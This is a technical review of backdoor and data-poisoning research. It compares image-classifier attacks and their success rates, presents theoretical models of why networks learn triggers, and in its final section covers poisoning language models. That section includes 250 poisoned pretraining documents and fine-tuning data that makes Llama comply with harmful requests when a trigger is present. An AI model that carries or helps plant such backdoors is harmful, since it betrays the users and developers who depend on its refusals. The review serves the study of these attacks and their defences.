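Just before its output, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. In most backdoored models, the representations of poisoned images form a separate cluster from those of real target-class images. A defender can look for the cluster and delete the images in it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed the two attacks to prevent this separation. The attacker puts the trigger on images from all classes but changes only some of their labels. For an image of class *y* and a target class *t*,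 the rule is

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta\\ y & \text{with probability } \eta\end{cases}$$

where η is the share of triggered images that keep their true labels. Because of these images, the network can't treat the trigger as sufficient evidence for the target class. It has to take the rest of the picture into account, so the representations of poisoned images mix more with those of clean ones.

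Qi and colleagues recognised that this would also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, they used weakened triggers in the training data and the full trigger at test time, which should outweigh what the network learned from the correctly labelled images.

Raising the poisoning rate from 0.3% to 5% multiplies the number of poisoned images by about 17, including those that are correctly labelled. The network can memorise a few correctly labelled ones as exceptions, but if there are many, it may learn that an image with the trigger often belongs to its original class. This is an inference from the design of the attack. Varying η at a fixed poisoning rate could test it.

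On the other three datasets, a higher poisoning rate increased Adap-Patch's success rate, from 3.0% to 66.7% on CIFAR-100, from 0.3% to 41.6% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 0.6% to 20.2% on Imagenette. At the lower poisoning rate, the network apparently never learned the weakened patches. Adap-Patch may therefore work best at some intermediate poisoning rate that depends on the dataset. An attacker who can't observe the training would have to guess that rate.

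The success at the lower rate on CIFAR-10 was repeatable. Tajalli and colleagues trained that configuration 15 times in all, with three target classes, and the ASR was at least 80% in 13 runs and 71.5% in the worst. In tests by He and colleagues, the ASR averaged 97.5% for Adap-Patch at a rate of 0.2%, and 76.5% for Adap-Blend.

The table has two other reversals, for Narcissus on Tiny-ImageNet and DFST on Imagenette. Both are differences of about 0.2 percentage points between single training runs and need no explanation.

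### Other networks and repeated training

Tajalli and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments on two other architectures at the higher poisoning rate. VGG16 is an older convolutional network, which means that, like ResNet18, it scans the picture with small filters. ViT-Small is a transformer that cuts the picture into squares and learns how they relate to each other. These are the results for the eight attacks they tested on all three:

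| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 28.7% | 23.4% |

BadNets, Narcissus and Blend worked on ResNet18, VGG16 and ViT-Small. BppAttack had a nearly perfect success rate on ResNet18, but its rate was 40 percentage points lower on VGG16 and only 3.5% on ViT-Small, barely above the expected baseline. Testing BppAttack only on ResNet18 would not have revealed these differences.

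The failures on ViT-Small may be partly due to its training, so they do not show that transformers in general resist faint triggers. Without a backdoor, this network classified only 80.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18. But a bad training run is unlikely to explain Adap-Patch's poor result at 5%, because that result appears in all three networks.

Most of the figures in the study come from a single run. To test how much chance affects them, the researchers retrained BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack on CIFAR-10 at a 5% rate with four more random seeds. For three of the attacks, the ASR varied by less than 0.5 percentage points. For WaNet it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and two of the five runs produced a weaker backdoor. The 98.5% in the main comparison therefore overstates what an attacker could expect from one attempt.

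Changing the target class mattered much less, altering the ASR by under one percentage point for all four attacks. Grond was also fairly stable, with an ASR of at least 80% in all 15 runs at the higher poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. But apart from Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, these repeats cover only the higher rate, where results are probably most stable. Figures such as 86.7% for BadNets on Imagenette could vary considerably more across repeats.

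### Backdoors written directly into the weights

Earlier attacks that edit weights also had high success rates, though DFBA reached 100% on all four datasets. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, modified trained models for handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces of public figures. They looked for neurons that the model could do without, strengthened those neurons' response to the trigger and connected them to the target label. The ASR was at least 96% in every backdoored model they reported, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

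On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues achieved an attack success rate of 100% with as few as 50 sample images, whereas ordinary poisoning needed at least 1,000 poisoned images for comparable results. The two numbers measure different things, because the attacker uses the 50 images to adjust the model's weights and does not need to add them to anyone's training set.

A related attack inserts a pretrained trigger detector into the model. Qi, Xie and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, trained a very narrow network to output a large number when the input contains the trigger and roughly zero otherwise. They then replaced an equally narrow part of the victim's model with this network and connected its output to the target class. The attacker has to know the model's architecture but not its original weights. The median attack success rate over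 ten attempts ranged, across architectures, from 99.65% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.91% to 100% on ImageNet.

The attacks sometimes greatly reduced clean accuracy. VGG-16, a large network with spare capacity, lost a median of 0.24 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.28 on ImageNet. MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones and similar devices, lost a median of 9.37 and 13.56 points. An owner who rechecked accuracy after a loss that large would probably notice that something was wrong.

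High success rates are less surprising for these attacks than for data poisoning, because the attacker decides how strongly the trigger affects the output and doesn't rely on someone else's training run to connect the two. With a copy of the model, the attacker can also test and correct the backdoor before passing the model on, which someone who poisons a public dataset usually can't do.

### The 2021 benchmark

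Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the clean-label experiment on different dataset sizes as part of a larger study of how well poisoning attacks work outside the conditions their inventors chose. They examined two backdoor attacks, both clean-label. The clean-label backdoor attack (CLBD) makes images of the target class slightly harder to recognise and then adds a patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor attack (HTBD) uses poisoned images without a visible trigger, altered so that the network represents them much like images that contain the trigger.

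The researchers first recreated one of the original set-ups for each attack and then changed one feature at a time. Each rate is based on 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes:

| Change to the original set-up | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Random flips and crops during training, with normalised data | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 80% | 18% |
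| Changes to poisoned images limited to 8/255 per pixel | 10% | 59% |
| Model first trained on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 2% | 25% |

Random flips and crops, known as data augmentation, are a standard way to improve accuracy, so a victim could defeat both attacks most of the time without knowing about them. HTBD's success also depended on the size of the patch. With the rest of the original set-up unchanged, it succeeded 69% of the time with an 8-by-8-pixel patch and 20% with a 3-by-3-pixel patch.

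Schwarzschild and colleagues tested all attacks with the same data, training procedures and limits. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the clean-label backdoor attack (CLBD) succeeded in 1% of trials and the hidden-trigger backdoor attack (HTBD) in 2.7%. Neither succeeded on Tiny-ImageNet. In the fine-tuning tests, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 10%. With rates this low, some of the successes may be ordinary classification errors.

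In their benchmark, no pixel of a poisoned image may change by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, even within the patch. Under this strict limit, the attacker has to teach the network an almost invisible trigger. The limit is reasonable if people inspect the training images, but in many large datasets nobody looks at each one. The benchmark also contains no dirty-label attack such as BadNets, so its results do not contradict the success rates near 100% for that attack.

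He and colleagues later tested the hidden-trigger attack and a clean-label attack of the same type as CLBD on CIFAR-10, mostly using the original papers' default settings. When the victim fine-tuned an existing ResNet18, the average success rates were 81.9% and 90.3%. In the benchmark's fine-tuning test on the same dataset, with an attacker who knew the model, the rates were 10% and 5%. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any single difference, but it shows that a success rate means little without its experimental conditions.

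Later attacks overcame some of the weaknesses the benchmark had exposed. In the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, Narcissus reached 98.9% on CIFAR-10 in a network trained from scratch, with 150 poisoned images instead of the benchmark's 500. However, it changed the training images by up to about 16/255 per pixel, twice the benchmark's limit, and made the trigger in the test images three times stronger than that. The 2021 results remain good evidence about the older attacks, but clean-label backdoors as a group have become more effective.

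### Selective reporting and the meaning of "near-perfect"

There are signs that researchers publish mainly the settings in which their attacks worked, which would make success rates in the literature look uniformly high. In Hong and colleagues' results table, a dash means either that a trigger was unsuitable or that handcrafting and ordinary poisoning both failed, so their claim of at least 96% excludes some unsuccessful combinations. They disclose this in the caption but not in the abstract. Tajalli and colleagues openly raised the lower poisoning rate to 2% for WaNet and BppAttack, which also left out results that would probably have been worse.

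Small experiments make it easier for a lucky result to be published, and nobody knows how many failed experiments went unpublished. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original paper on HTBD reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10. Papers on two poisoning attacks without triggers used 30 and 50 trials and focused on particular pairs of classes. When Schwarzschild's team retested those pairs, the attacks succeeded 80% and 83% of the time, compared with 92% and 88% for randomly chosen pairs. Fixed choices can distort a result in either direction.

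Three groups, including the one that invented BadNets, obtained success rates of 99.9% or more with the attack, using small patches on simple datasets. The comparison on four datasets confirms these figures at a 5% poisoning rate. Selective reporting can't account for them, but it is a better explanation for the impression that nearly every attack performs this well.

If "near-perfect" means an ASR of at least 95%, 35 of the 76 models in that comparison qualify: 22 of the 36 at the higher poisoning rates, 9 of the 36 at the lower rates, and all four DFBA models. At a threshold of 99%, 26 qualify. These shares depend on which attacks the researchers selected, and several of those attacks are designed to give up some success for concealment.

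The term "near-perfect" is accurate for BadNets and Blend at a 5% poisoning rate on all four datasets with ResNet18, and for DFST at both poisoning rates. It also fits attacks that edit the weights, if the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable. WaNet meets the threshold at 5% in the main comparison, but not in every training run. BppAttack meets it at 5% on three of the datasets, and only with ResNet18.

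Backdoor attacks usually fall short of near-perfect success when the attacker can alter only 0.3% of the data and has no influence on the training. Of the 20 such cases in the comparison, four reached a 95% success rate: BadNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Narcissus on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, this meant altering 60% of the target class.

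## Why networks learn triggers from few examples

A trigger can be the easiest pattern in a training set to learn. Photos of stop signs differ in angle, lighting and background, so recognising the signs takes many features. The poisoned copies all have the same yellow square and the same label, "speed limit", so a single rule fits them all. Learning that rule barely lowers accuracy on clean images, because they do not contain the square. According to *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020), the underlying intuition about backdoors is that poisoning creates a strong correlation between trigger and label, which neural networks are flexible enough to learn even though the labels are wrong.

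A few poisoned examples can have a large effect on training because the loss is high when a network is confidently wrong. Image classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. Suppose a half-trained network gives the labelled class a probability of 90% on clean images and 1% on poisoned ones. The loss is about 0.1 per clean image and 4.6 per poisoned image. If 1% of the images are poisoned, they account for about 31% of the total loss, and the network can remove nearly all of their share by learning one pattern.

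Measurements during training mostly support this account. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). *BackdoorBench* (2024) attributes this to all poisoned examples pushing the network towards the same class, so that their changes to the weights reinforce each other. However, it also found that with BadNets the loss fell more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones, yet the attack success rate (ASR) still ended up high, so a backdoor can succeed without being learned quickly.

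Grosse and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 so briefly that they classified only about 60% of clean images correctly, yet the backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered ones. A network can evidently learn a trigger long before it is good at its ordinary task. When the researchers added random noise to test images, the predicted class changed less often for images with a working trigger than for clean images, especially when the backdoor was very successful. This suggests that the trigger influences the prediction more than the rest of the image does.

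### Fewer poisoned examples or a weaker trigger

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the strength of the trigger, in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

The model has two classes of equal size. The points in each class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class (the poison fraction), moves each of these points a distance α (the trigger strength) in a fixed direction *v*, and gives it the other class's label. Since π refers to one class only, π = 1% means a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

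The classifier is a single quadratic neuron:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c$$

The sign of *f* determines the class. The term *w·x* is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The squared term measures how far the input lies along a direction *u*, and β sets how strongly the neuron responds to that distance. Training minimises the average squared difference between *f* and the labels, which are +1 and −1.

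Seddik and Seddik compare two ways of training. In the first, often called lazy training, the network's internal features stay as they were at the start and only the final weighting changes. In the model, this amounts to removing the squared term. In the second, the network learns its features, so *u* adapts to the poisoned data, and the calculation assumes it lines up with the trigger as well as possible.

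With fixed features, training tilts *w* away from the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα, because the target label is −1 and the trigger has to lower the score. A test input with the trigger has moved a distance α in the trigger's direction, so its score falls in proportion to πα × α = πα². To keep the success rate constant as π shrinks, the attacker has to keep πα² constant, which means

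$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}.$$

With learned features, training makes β proportional to πα². The neuron then multiplies β by the square of the distance the trigger has moved the input, so the score changes in proportion to πα² × α² = πα⁴. Keeping this constant requires only

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}.$$

An attacker who uses 100 times less poison therefore needs a trigger √100 = 10 times stronger with fixed features, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. With 10,000 times less poison, the factors are 100 and 10. For a classifier with a clean accuracy of 93.3% and a poison fraction of 0.01%, an ASR of 90% requires, according to the formulas, a trigger about 250 standard deviations long with fixed features and about 19 with learned ones. The standard deviation here is that of the clean data in the trigger's direction.

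### Why success stops just short of 100%

Let *S* be the distance from each class's centre to the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations. Clean accuracy is then Φ(*S*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For a small π, a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and learned features, Seddik and Seddik obtain

$$\text{ASR}=\Phi\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{q}{4+q}\right),\qquad q=\pi\alpha^4T^4.$$

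*T* converts the trigger's strength into standard deviations. When *q* is zero, the ASR equals Φ(−*S*), the classifier's ordinary error rate, which is also the baseline rate here. As the trigger gets stronger, *q*/(4 + *q*) approaches 1, and the expression in brackets approaches

$$-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}=-S+\frac{1}{S}+2S=S+\frac{1}{S}.$$

The ASR therefore cannot exceed Φ(*S* + 1/*S*) when π is very small. Because (*S* − 1)² is never negative, *S*² + 1 is at least 2*S*, so *S* + 1/*S* is at least 2 and the limit is at least Φ(2), or about 97.7%. With fixed features the limit is the same, but reaching it takes a much stronger trigger.

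| *S* | Clean accuracy | Highest possible ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.4% |

The attack's success rate in this model can approach 100% but never reach it, because the squared loss penalises a score for overshooting its label as well as for falling short. With a very strong trigger, the average score of triggered inputs settles at −1, the value of the target label. Scores still vary between inputs, with a standard deviation of *S*/(1 + *S*²), so a few remain above zero and keep their original class. Dividing the distance from −1 to zero by this standard deviation gives *S* + 1/*S* again.

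Most image classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the score moves further past the boundary, so the exact ceiling probably doesn't apply to them. BadNets reached 100% success in several tests by Tajalli and colleagues.

### Checks on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested their formulas on pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the average and spread of each pair, then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values. For each poison fraction π, they searched for the weakest trigger that gave an ASR of 60% or 90%. The required strength scaled roughly as π^(−1/4) with learned features and π^(−1/2) with fixed features, as predicted.

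This confirms the formulas for realistic averages and spreads, but the training points were not actual images. The poison fractions ranged from 1% to 36% of one class, or 0.5% to 18% of all the data. Many attacks use smaller fractions, where the difference between the two kinds of training should matter most. The researchers also trained a neural network both ways on the three datasets, and it needed a weaker trigger with learned features at every poison fraction tested. This supports the direction of the effect in a more realistic model.

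Some other reported results do not fit the theory. At π = 1% and the weakest trigger, the ASR on MNIST was 97% with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, although the theory predicts that it should be the same. Some success rates on MNIST round to 100%, above the ceiling of about 99.2% that a clean accuracy of 97% implies. The large gap in ASR on MNIST may therefore be partly due to differences between the classifiers that the theory leaves out.

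The assumption that *u* lines up with the trigger can be relaxed. Learned features begin to help the attacker once the overlap between *u* and the trigger exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 10% for π = 0.01%. A random direction among the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have an overlap of about 2%. When the researchers trained *u* along with everything else, the overlap was 95% of the maximum for a moderate trigger and 64% for a very strong one.

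### When a stronger trigger backfires

These calculations assume the attacker uses the same trigger in training and afterwards. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the training trigger. They trained ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger in 5% of the images. As the training trigger got stronger, the ASR rose to a peak and then fell.

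The cause is that a network can fit strongly marked examples with only a small weight on the trigger. Multiplied by a fainter trigger at test time, that weight changes the score too little. For linear classifiers with a squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the response to the trigger's direction is approximately

$$\frac{k_1\alpha}{k_2+k_3\alpha^2},$$

where the *k*s are positive constants. This grows in proportion to α when α is small and shrinks as 1/α when it is large. An attacker limited to a small sticker on a real sign may therefore do worse by training with a very bright one. The result also helps explain why some attacks deliberately use a weakened trigger in the training data and the full one at test time.

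### Directions in which clean data hardly vary

A trigger's direction matters as well as its strength. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive upper and lower limits on the errors of a poisoned model. Their upper limit is simplest when the error is the absolute difference between the model's predicted probability and the correct one. As long as the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the classes,

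$$\text{error on triggered inputs}\le\frac{R+h}{\rho}.$$

Here ρ is the poisoning rate, and *R* is the model's average error in estimating probabilities over the whole poisoned dataset. *h* measures how often clean inputs lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average in the trigger's direction. An attack works well when *h* is small, because the trigger then moves inputs to a region with almost no clean ones, and the network can give that region any label without making mistakes elsewhere.

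For Gaussian data, the best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean inputs vary least. The trigger's required length grows only as √(ln *n*), where *n* is the number of training examples, so a million examples require a trigger about 1.4 times as long as 1,000 examples do. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily weak trigger can succeed, given enough data. MNIST comes close to this case, which helps explain why a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark worked so well for Gu and colleagues.

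The other two analyses agree about which directions suit a trigger. Flynn and colleagues prove that low-variance directions are best against linear classifiers trained with a squared loss, and they find the same pattern in ResNet-18. In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, the trigger strength an attack needs is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger, at least when the trigger follows one of the data's main axes of variation. Their text says high-variance directions are easier for the attacker, but this contradicts their own definition of *T*.

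Evidence from full attacks is less clear. When Wang and colleagues raised the pixel values of a patch on CIFAR-10 from 15 to 30 out of 255, the attack's success rate rose from 87% to 99%, which supports the prediction about strength. They also found that WaNet, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend change low-variance dimensions more than BadNets does, relative to the normal variation there, and they take this as confirmation that these attacks are more effective. But in the later comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, BadNets had a higher ASR on CIFAR-10 than all three. Its patch is much more conspicuous, and the two Adap attacks deliberately keep some correct labels, so direction was only one of several influences on ASR.

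The upper limit is also of little use for attacks with very few poisoned examples, because it divides by the poisoning rate ρ. With ρ = 0.3% and *R* = 1%, the limit on the error is more than 300%, so it does not rule out any error rate. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as ρ approaches zero.

### Spare capacity and the size of the dataset

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, relate the success of backdoor attacks to whether a type of model can learn an extra rule. They define its memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which it can assign any labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. If the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, a successful backdoor exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires the model to fit all the clean and poisoned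 training examples.

A linear classifier illustrates both cases. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates but clean inputs vary in only 60 directions. The other 40 directions have no effect on clean accuracy, so the classifier can use any of them to respond to a trigger, and its memorisation capacity is at least 40. If the clean inputs instead fill a solid region around the boundary between the classes, tilting the boundary to fit a trigger misclassifies some of them, so the capacity is zero.

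When there is room, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is on the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the acceptable failure rate on triggered inputs and δ is the chance that the attack as a whole fails. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how complicated a set of rules a type of model can represent. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. Adding a million clean examples would therefore not increase the number of poisoned ones required.

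The formula greatly overestimates how many poisoned examples an attack needs. A network with millions of weights typically has a VC dimension in the millions too, but BadNets reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images. The formula explains why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data, but not why so few are enough.

The two theories make different predictions for larger datasets. If a dataset becomes 100 times larger while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, π falls by a factor of 100. According to Seddik and Seddik, the attacker then needs a trigger 3.2 times stronger, or 100 times as many poisoned examples with the old trigger. They offer this result as a mechanism for the finding that attacks on language models of different sizes need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. But under their formulas, the attack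 still gets harder as the dataset grows, though less so than with fixed features. Manoj and Blum's result fits a constant number better.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about clean data. In the Gaussian model, clean inputs vary in every direction, so any response to the trigger's direction also adds noise to the scores of clean inputs. The more clean examples there are, the more this noise contributes to the total loss. In the linear example with 40 unused directions, responding to a trigger adds no such noise. Real images probably fall between these cases, varying very little in some directions.

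Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their clean-label attack succeeded far more often on larger datasets at the same poisoning rate, which also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters. Under the Gaussian model, which is defined for unlimited data, the success rate would not change. However, the number of clean images rose too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the poisoned ones.

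A network with enough capacity to learn its ordinary task may not have enough to learn a backdoor as well. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that some hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, can produce models that are accurate on clean inputs and robust to backdoor poisoning. High success rates therefore depend partly on the victim's training choices.

### Triggers as unusually strong features

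Capacity determines whether a network can learn a trigger, but a network could also fit the poisoned examples by memorising each one separately. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, treat the trigger as a feature like any other and measure how much the network relies on it. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with a feature when *k* other training examples have the same feature. They measure this output as a margin, which is high when the model favours the example's label. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more example:

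$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

In one experiment, researchers added a small red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them as one target class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more poisoned images a model's training set contained, the more strongly the model assigned the target label to other images with the square. Its output on clean images hardly changed. The models had therefore learned a rule that carried over to images they had not trained on.

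Adding more poisoned images eventually stops raising the attack success rate (ASR). In a test with 5% of the images poisoned, each model trained on about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more made almost no difference. Similarly, BadNets on CIFAR-10 already had an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, so raising the rate to 5% could not improve it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose that a successful trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and their estimates supported this in seven of eight set-ups. The exception, with 5% of the data poisoned, also fitted once they trained on smaller subsets. But the claim is partly true by definition. If a trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned examples but works when all of them are included, the model's response to it must rise quickly at some point as poisoned examples are added. High strength is therefore largely another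 description of a successful attack, and doesn't explain why a particular trigger became strong.

The idea is more informative about clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct. With 1.5% of the images poisoned, the models classified 75.6% of triggered test images correctly after a clean-label attack, compared with 19.9% after one of the dirty-label attacks. A perfect attack would leave about 10% correct, because the test included images from the target class. The difference is consistent with correct labels leaving the network less to gain from learning the trigger.

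Some strong features act like triggers without any attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier trained on clean data predict "tennis ball". They also pasted hats onto some training images of cats without changing any labels, and the resulting models tended to classify other images with hats as cats. They argue that without assumptions about what normal data look like, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature that predicts the label.

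## Success rates on language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can poison the data at either stage. Because the output is text rather than a label, researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack, and their choice can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR).

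### Measuring success when the output is text

The simplest test is whether the response contains a fixed string. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) uses this test, with the attacker's target text as the string. The test is easy to run and requires no judgement, but it can miscount successes. One of the paper's targets is a sentence agreeing to help with a harmful request. The test counts a success when a model writes that sentence and then nothing harmful, but not when it gives harmful help in other words.

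Another method is to count every response that isn't a refusal as a success, as Makhlouf and colleagues do. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether each response complied with the harmful request. A judge can recognise compliance in any wording, but its mistakes affect the ASR.

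Some language models work as agents, which carry out actions such as running commands or buying goods. An attack on an agent succeeds when the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a benchmark of seven attacks on four kinds of agent, also measures how often the agent completes the user's own task while the trigger is present. A user is less likely to notice the attacker's action if the agent also completes the task.

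Two reasonable measures can give very different results for the same outputs. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a related attack that works through examples in the prompt, without changing the training data. On school maths problems, 82.5% of Llama-2-7B's answers contained the attacker's false reasoning step, but only 8.6% reached the number the attacker wanted.

If the attacker wants gibberish, there is no target text to look for, so researchers use perplexity, the measure of how improbable a text is. For a text of *N* tokens,

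$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one.

Souly and colleagues measure how much the average perplexity rises when they add the trigger to a prompt. This is not an ASR, because it does not give the share of prompts on which the attack works. An average rise of 200 could mean a rise of 200 on every prompt, or 400 on half of them and none on the rest.

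### 250 poisoned documents

The study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned data when the model and its training set are larger. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient.

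The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens. To separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 configurations with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

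At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. By the end of training, the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200, and the researchers consider a rise of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table gives their share of the training data, along with the approximate final rise in perplexity from charts Anthropic published.

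| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035%, or 1 token in 29,000 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001%, or 1 in 95,000 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003%, or 1 in 330,000 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016%, or 1 in 620,000 | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet its backdoor was at least as strong. The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, so 250 documents may be close to the minimum at that size. With 500 documents, all four models ended with a rise of 355 to 460.

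The same charts help explain why 100 poisoned documents were too few. In the runs with 250, perplexity started to climb after about 45% of training in the 2-billion-parameter model (roughly 110 poisoned documents), 55–60% in the two largest models (140–150) and 75% in the smallest (190). A run with 100 ends before reaching any of these counts. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text hardly changed how many poisoned documents a model had to be trained on.

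Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a behaviour that has a proper ASR, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, from the halfway point with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The ASR came close to 100%, and it again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and very little on their share of the data.

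The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. The researchers suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In one test, four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough for a high ASR. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, though concentrating them in so few batches probably accounts for part of the difference.

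The number may also be only approximately constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which tested gibberish and a switch to French, found that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and on how far training has progressed.

### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The ASR depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect phrase.

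They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. The ASR passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how large each update is, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR from 20 to 90.

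For the Llama results, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To keep the ASR constant as *n* grows, 0.86^β × ln *n* has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, so β must rise by ln(5/3)/ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. According to the formula, then, a dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples. This fits Manoj and Blum's analysis better than Seddik and Seddik's Gaussian model.

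However, nearly all the extra clean examples in the Llama experiment were harmless instructions, which have little to do with how a model should treat a harmful request. The number of clean harmful requests, which the model learned to refuse, always equalled the number of poisoned ones. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data barely weakens the attack. Adding 100,000 refusals might have a different effect.

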